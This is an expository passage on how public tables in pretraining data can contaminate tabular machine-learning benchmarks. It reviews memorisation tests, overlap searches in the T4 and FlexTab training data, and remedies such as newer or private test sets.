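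Papers can avoid most of the confusion by stating the leaderboard's version and date, and by reporting scores for each dataset alongside the Elo rating. Recreating an old version may be harder. In early 2026 the code repository for *TabArena: A Living Benchmark for Machine Learning on Tabular Data* had no numbered releases, so a reader who wanted the code behind a particular leaderboard had to search the commit history.

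## Public tables and pretrained models: test data seen before the test

Some pretrained models rank near the top of TabArena's leaderboard. A fixed split controls which rows these models learn from during the experiment, but not which rows their developers trained them on beforehand. OpenML and the UCI repository publish whole tables, including the labels, so the pretraining data may already contain a benchmark's test rows, a problem researchers call contamination.

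Let $P$ be the pretraining data, $T$ the training rows of the task and $x$ a test row. A pretrained model's prediction depends on all three:

$$\hat y = f(x;\,T,\,P).$$

The split keeps the test rows out of the training set $T$, but the pretraining data $P$ may still contain them. If it does, a pretrained model might gain an advantage over XGBoost on the same split, because XGBoost is not pretrained.

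Two kinds of model raise this problem. Language models can predict from tables if someone writes each row as text, such as "age: 39, education: Bachelors", and asks for the missing value. Their training data includes much of the public web, which holds many copies of well-known tables. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, take the whole labelled training table and the test rows as a single input and return all the predictions at once.

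### Completing rows from memory

The simplest test for contamination is to show a language model consecutive rows of a public table and ask for the next one. If it reproduces a long row exactly, it has almost certainly seen the table. Bordt and colleagues (2024) built a set of such tests. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports that Bordt's team found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word, including all of Iris and Wine, two small UCI datasets. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when the team altered the tables so that memorised values no longer helped.

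A model that fails these tests may still have seen the data. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the tests on six other models, most of them small. On Iris, one model completed 182 of 250 rows and another completed five. On the Adult census table, no model completed a single row in 250 attempts, although the table has been online since 1996.

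### Multiple-choice questions about a table

Silvestri and colleagues therefore developed an easier test with two kinds of five-option multiple-choice question. A completion question hides about 20% of a row's input columns (three of the 14 in Adult) and asks which set of values belongs there. An existence question shows five full rows, four of them altered, and asks which one is real. Each version of a dataset gets 200 questions of each kind, mostly about rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess.

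They asked the same questions about four versions of each dataset:

- the real table
- a table with every column resampled independently, which keeps how common each value is but destroys the rows
- a table with each value consistently swapped for another from the same column
- a table with meaningless codes in place of the column names and categories.

A model counts as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real table, at the 1% level. With 200 questions, that takes about 30% correct answers, compared with 20% for guessing. These are the results for six of the seven models tested:

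| Dataset | Models with a detected signal |
|---|---|
| Adult | 6 of 6 |
| Titanic passengers | 6 of 6 |
| Credit card defaults | 5 of 6 |
| Iris | 4 of 6 |
| Blood donations, diabetes, gamma rays, mushrooms | none |
| An artificial table, as a control | none |

Chance can't explain 21 positive results at this threshold, but general knowledge might. Anyone who knows that husbands are usually men can rule out some wrong answers about Adult without having seen the table. The wrong answers use values that occur somewhere in the column, so they will often be implausible together. Scores on the Titanic data dropped sharply when codes replaced the names and categories, but this change hinders the use of general knowledge as well as memory. A better control would be a new table with the same columns but rows collected after the model's training, such as a later census survey.

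The questions also never hide the target column. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the model knows which people in Adult earned more than $50,000. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much contamination raises benchmark scores. They also warn that a negative result doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. The mushroom table is old and public, so the models may well have been trained on it.

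### Tabula-8B and its training tables

Gorla and Puduppully studied Tabula-8B, which Gardner and colleagues had made by training the language model Llama 3 further on T4, a collection of about 4 million tables from web pages and code repositories. T4 is published, so Gorla and Puduppully could look for the test rows in it directly. Gardner and colleagues had reported that Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN when only a few labelled rows were available. They had also acknowledged that up to a third of their benchmark tables might occur in T4, but expected little effect.

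The re-examination used 165 of the benchmark's datasets, all originally from Kaggle. Tabula-8B had an average accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 48.7% for always giving the most common answer. Gorla and Puduppully call the difference between the two accuracies lift, and it depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Datasets | Median lift (points) | Datasets with no lift |
|---|---|---|---|
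| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| More than two classes | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Which quarter of the values a number falls in | 46 | 32.6 | 5 |

This baseline is harder to beat than it looks because it predicts the most common class among the test rows, while the model gets only four labelled examples, too few to determine the class proportions. So failing to beat it doesn't prove that Tabula-8B learned nothing about tables.

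The search of T4 concentrated on the ten datasets with the highest accuracy and found problems in eight:

| Dataset | Accuracy | What T4 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Women's participation in the labour force | 99.6% | all 753 rows, with labels |
| Pokémon types | 99.0% | the right answer for all 98 test cases looked up |
| Five series of stock and Bitcoin prices | at least 98.8% | copies of test records that include the closing price to predict |
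| Peloton workouts | 99.4% | no workouts, but many dates with their weekdays |

The second fault in the price series is a leaking input column, the adjusted closing price, which is usually almost the same as the closing price. In the Peloton task, the model must give the weekday of a workout from its date. Gorla and Puduppully count this as leakage because one of the dates appears with its weekday in 844 unrelated records. But a calendar gives the same answer, so the fault is in the task, and cleaning the training data would not fix it.

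They didn't search for the datasets on which Tabula-8B did badly. If T4 contains just as many of those, its presence there explains little. A comparison with two other models helps with this. Gorla and Puduppully trained Llama 3 on 50,000 general instructions without any tables, and tested it on the 119 datasets in the first two rows of the table above:

| Model | Accuracy | Average lift (points) |
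|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without further training | 47.7% | −9.4 |
| Llama 3 trained on general instructions | 58.6% | 1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 |

They stress that the second model recovers 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. That figure is misleading, because always giving the most common answer would recover about 90%. The second model's lift is only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. Some of Tabula-8B's remaining advantage comes from contaminated datasets, but these results don't show that all of it does.

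The evidence is stronger for tasks about numbers. For these tasks, the comparison model also received 10,000 examples of the answer format, taken from 20 other datasets. On 12 stock and financial datasets, Tabula-8B had an average lift of 66.1 points and the comparison model 48.2. On the 14 other datasets, the lifts were 6.5 and 6.7. Tabula-8B therefore led only where copies of the data are common on the web. But 14 datasets is a small sample, and nobody checked whether T4 contains them too.

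### Pretraining on synthetic and real tables

Most developers of tabular foundation models avoid direct overlap by pretraining on synthetic tables, which a program generates from random relationships between columns. TabPFNv2 learned from more than 100 million of them. A synthetic table is extremely unlikely to contain rows from a public benchmark.

Training on real tables can improve such a model, though. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) continued training TabPFNv2 on 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle. They normalised AUC so that the worst model on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. On 29 datasets from the AutoML Benchmark, the model's average normalised AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.976.

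To keep the test datasets out of training, Garg and colleagues used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, since every test dataset was smaller. They also compared names, sizes and column names, searched for identical rows and columns, and read the descriptions to find tables with a common source. Training on the Kaggle tables alone produced about two thirds of the improvement, although all the test datasets came from OpenML. This suggests that overlap was not the main cause of the improvement, but it is not conclusive, because people often upload the same table to both sites.

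*TabPFN-2.5* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2025), the report on a later model from Prior Labs, describes two versions. One was trained only on synthetic tables. The other, Real-TabPFN-2.5, was trained further on 43 real tables, 20 from OpenML and 23 from Kaggle. The developers checked the real tables against TabArena and their internal benchmarks, and report a strong improvement on TabArena. The two versions were much closer on the 94 biomedical datasets in *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), with average ranks of 8.05 and 8.25 among 21 models.

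Real-TabPFN-2.5 passed the check against TabArena, but its training data overlaps with other benchmarks. Its 43 training tables include "artificial-characters" and "eye_movements", which Rubachev and colleagues found in older benchmarks, where both have data leakage. Anyone who tests the model on those benchmarks has to exclude the two datasets from the results.

### FlexTab's overlap with TabArena

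The software company SAP trained its tabular foundation model, FlexTab, on about 300,000 real tables from public sources. Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026), in *FlexTab*, searched these tables for the 158 datasets they used for evaluation.

Their first method turned every cell into a number and added up the numbers in each row, so that identical rows get the same sum even if the columns are in a different order. It flagged eight datasets. A small change, such as storing 3 as 3.0, is enough to hide a copy from this method. They therefore also used a neural network that estimates how much two tables overlap, had a language model examine the most similar pairs, and checked the remaining matches by hand. This raised the total to 25:

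| Benchmark | Datasets | Found in the training tables |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 | 15 |
| TALENT-Tiny | 36 | 6 |
| CARTE and TextTab | 71 | 4 |

In two cases, the matching tables lacked the target column. The true number may be higher because the second method used at most 10,000 rows of each training table and examined only the three closest matches for each dataset.

Polewczyk and colleagues believe that the overlap had little effect. Their first argument is that training used each table only a few times, with random rows and a random column as the target. The published figures are about 30 million training steps and 300,000 tables, which works out to roughly 100 uses per table if each step uses one table and all are equally likely. In a table with 20 columns, the benchmark's own target would be chosen about five times. That leaves a small opportunity to memorise labels, and the model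 could also learn how the other columns are related.

They also point out that FlexTab did better than its competitors on CARTE, where they found only two contaminated datasets, and worse on TabArena, where they found 15. This comparison can't isolate the effect of contamination, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. CARTE's tables contain a lot of meaningful text, which FlexTab can interpret and TabPFNv2.6 largely can't, while TabArena's tables are mostly numbers. Contamination could raise FlexTab's TabArena score by several points and still leave it behind its competitors.

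Polewczyk and colleagues recognised this problem and made a better comparison within the two mostly numerical benchmarks, TabArena and TALENT-Tiny. For each dataset, they took FlexTab's score and subtracted that of TabPFNv2.6, which learned from synthetic tables. The median difference was −0.2 points on clean datasets and −0.3 on contaminated ones. Two tests found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.21 and 0.24), but a third, which is more sensitive to extreme values, found one.

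This is good evidence against a large advantage on most of the contaminated datasets, but much weaker evidence against a large advantage on a few. Suppose FlexTab had memorised enough to gain 5 points on three of the 21 contaminated datasets and nothing on the rest. The median would hardly move, but the average over the 21 would rise by 0.7 points. The first of the two tests, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, compares the share of datasets in each group that fall below each possible score difference. With groups of 21 and 66 datasets, these shares must differ by about 34 percentage points at some score difference to be significant at the 5% level, and changing three datasets out of 21 can shift them by at most 14 points.

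TabPFNv2.6 may not be a perfectly neutral reference either. If its developers used public tables to choose between versions, it could have a slight advantage on the same popular datasets, which would hide some of FlexTab's own advantage.

The direct test would be to retrain FlexTab without the 25 overlapping datasets and compare the two models. The original pretraining took about a week on eight GPUs, so a large company could afford to repeat it.

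*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) also compared results on overlapping and other datasets, within a single field, for two models pretrained on real data. One of them ranked fifth among nine foundation models on both of the datasets it had probably seen, the same as its median rank overall. This suggests that the overlap gave it no advantage, but two datasets are too few to rule one out. The study's comparison on predicting losses from defaulted loans is more useful, because neither model's documented training data contained any of those datasets.

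### How to keep test data unseen

Removing overlapping tables before pretraining is the most obvious remedy, but they have to be found first. For FlexTab, exact matching found only eight of the 25. The labour force data in T4 had slightly different column names from the benchmark's copy, so a search for identical names would have missed it.

Contamination can also pass from one model to another. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*TabFORGE*, 2026) built a generator of artificial tables on the first layers of Real-TabPFN-2.5, so the generator's pretraining history includes the 43 real tables. Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, 2026) trained a language model on T4 and used it to add columns to the input of TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. TabICLv2's accuracy on CARTE rose from 70.5% to 81.0%. Much of this gain may come from understanding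 the text in CARTE's tables, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much comes from having seen the tables before. Developers who reuse a model therefore need to check the training data of every component.

Pretraining on synthetic tables rules out direct overlap with test data, but real benchmarks can still influence the model. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) tested TabPFNv2 on 300 datasets and had to exclude 27, because TabPFNv2's developers had used them to choose which saved version of the model to release. TabPFN-2.5's developers scored about 100 trial models on an internal set of validation tables. Choosing among 100 models reveals far less about a table than training on its labels does, so this is a smaller problem than direct overlap. But synthetic tables can't replace the text from which language models get their general knowledge.

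A third remedy is to test on data newer than the model. The Census Bureau repeats its American Community Survey every year, so researchers could give a model the same income task with people surveyed after its training ended. A lower score on the new rows might mean that the model had memorised the old ones, or just that the new rows are harder. Running XGBoost on both sets would help to separate the two explanations:

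$$\text{estimated advantage} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}})_{\text{pretrained}} - (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}})_{\text{XGBoost}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on each set. The estimate assumes that the change in the data affects both models equally, which may not hold. New data also stay new only until developers train the next model, and a date in a new table still reveals its weekday.

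Private test data stay usable for longer. Netflix and Kaggle hid only the labels and gave the inputs to every participant, but a benchmark for pretrained models should keep the whole table private. Prior Labs has such a benchmark, with more than 100 uses of proprietary data from healthcare, finance and other industries, and TabPFN-2.5 outperformed tuned boosted trees on it. Outsiders can't check this result, and the company that chose the datasets also sells the model. An independent organisation with no model of its own would be a more credible host.

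The host also has to get the private rows to the model. If the developers release the model's parameters, the host can run it on its own server without sending the data elsewhere. TabPFN-2.5, for example, is available both as a local package and as a cloud service. With a cloud service, the host must send the data to the provider, and a tabular foundation model needs the training labels as well as the inputs. In ten-fold cross-validation, the first request contains the labels of 90% of the rows and the second contains the remaining labels, so the provider has the complete table after two requests.

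With a single holdout, the test labels stay on the host's server, but the provider of a cloud model receives the test inputs and all the labelled training rows. If the provider stores these and trains its next model on them, the benchmark is no longer private. A host that wants to test cloud models repeatedly therefore needs a contract that forbids this, or a new table each time.
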